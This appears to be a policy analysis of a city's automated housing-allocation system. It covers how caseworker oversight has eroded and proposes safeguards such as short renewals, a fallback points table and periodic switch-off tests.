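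The reserved decisions have become a formality. The grant requires a trained caseworker to sign refusals, but a manager from the parks department signs about 15 a week. The clause was flawed from the start, because a system that ranks 60 people for 45 places also determines which 15 will go without. A caseworker who met an applicant could still have moved her up the list, but the parks manager has no basis for doing so.

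The standards still look clear, but someone has to decide whether addiction counts as a serious illness, and the system may have been deciding that in its own way for months. The auditor used to ask the city's caseworkers to help judge the files, and now can check only that the documents are complete. The activation clause still prevents the director from letting the system decide evictions without the council's vote, but he can truthfully tell the council that it has no alternative to renewal.

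The council could renew for only three months and borrow caseworkers from a neighbouring city to train new ones. It could also replace the system with a one-page points table that any clerk could apply. The table would miss things the system detects, and some people would wait longer than they should. But the council could then switch the system off without stopping all placements.

The capacity clause would have worked better if breaking it had consequences early. For example, if the number of caseworkers stayed below three for 30 days, the clause could have let the city stop paying the vendor's fee and spend the money on replacements. It could also have required the council to vote within 60 days on whether to continue. If the first caseworker had left in month five, two others could still have trained a successor.

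The city could also switch the system off for one week every three months and let the remaining caseworkers run the service with the points table. Some applicants would get worse decisions in those weeks, but the council would learn by month three whether it could manage without the system. The vendor's fee would depend on the result of these tests, so the vendor would also want the city to keep its caseworkers.
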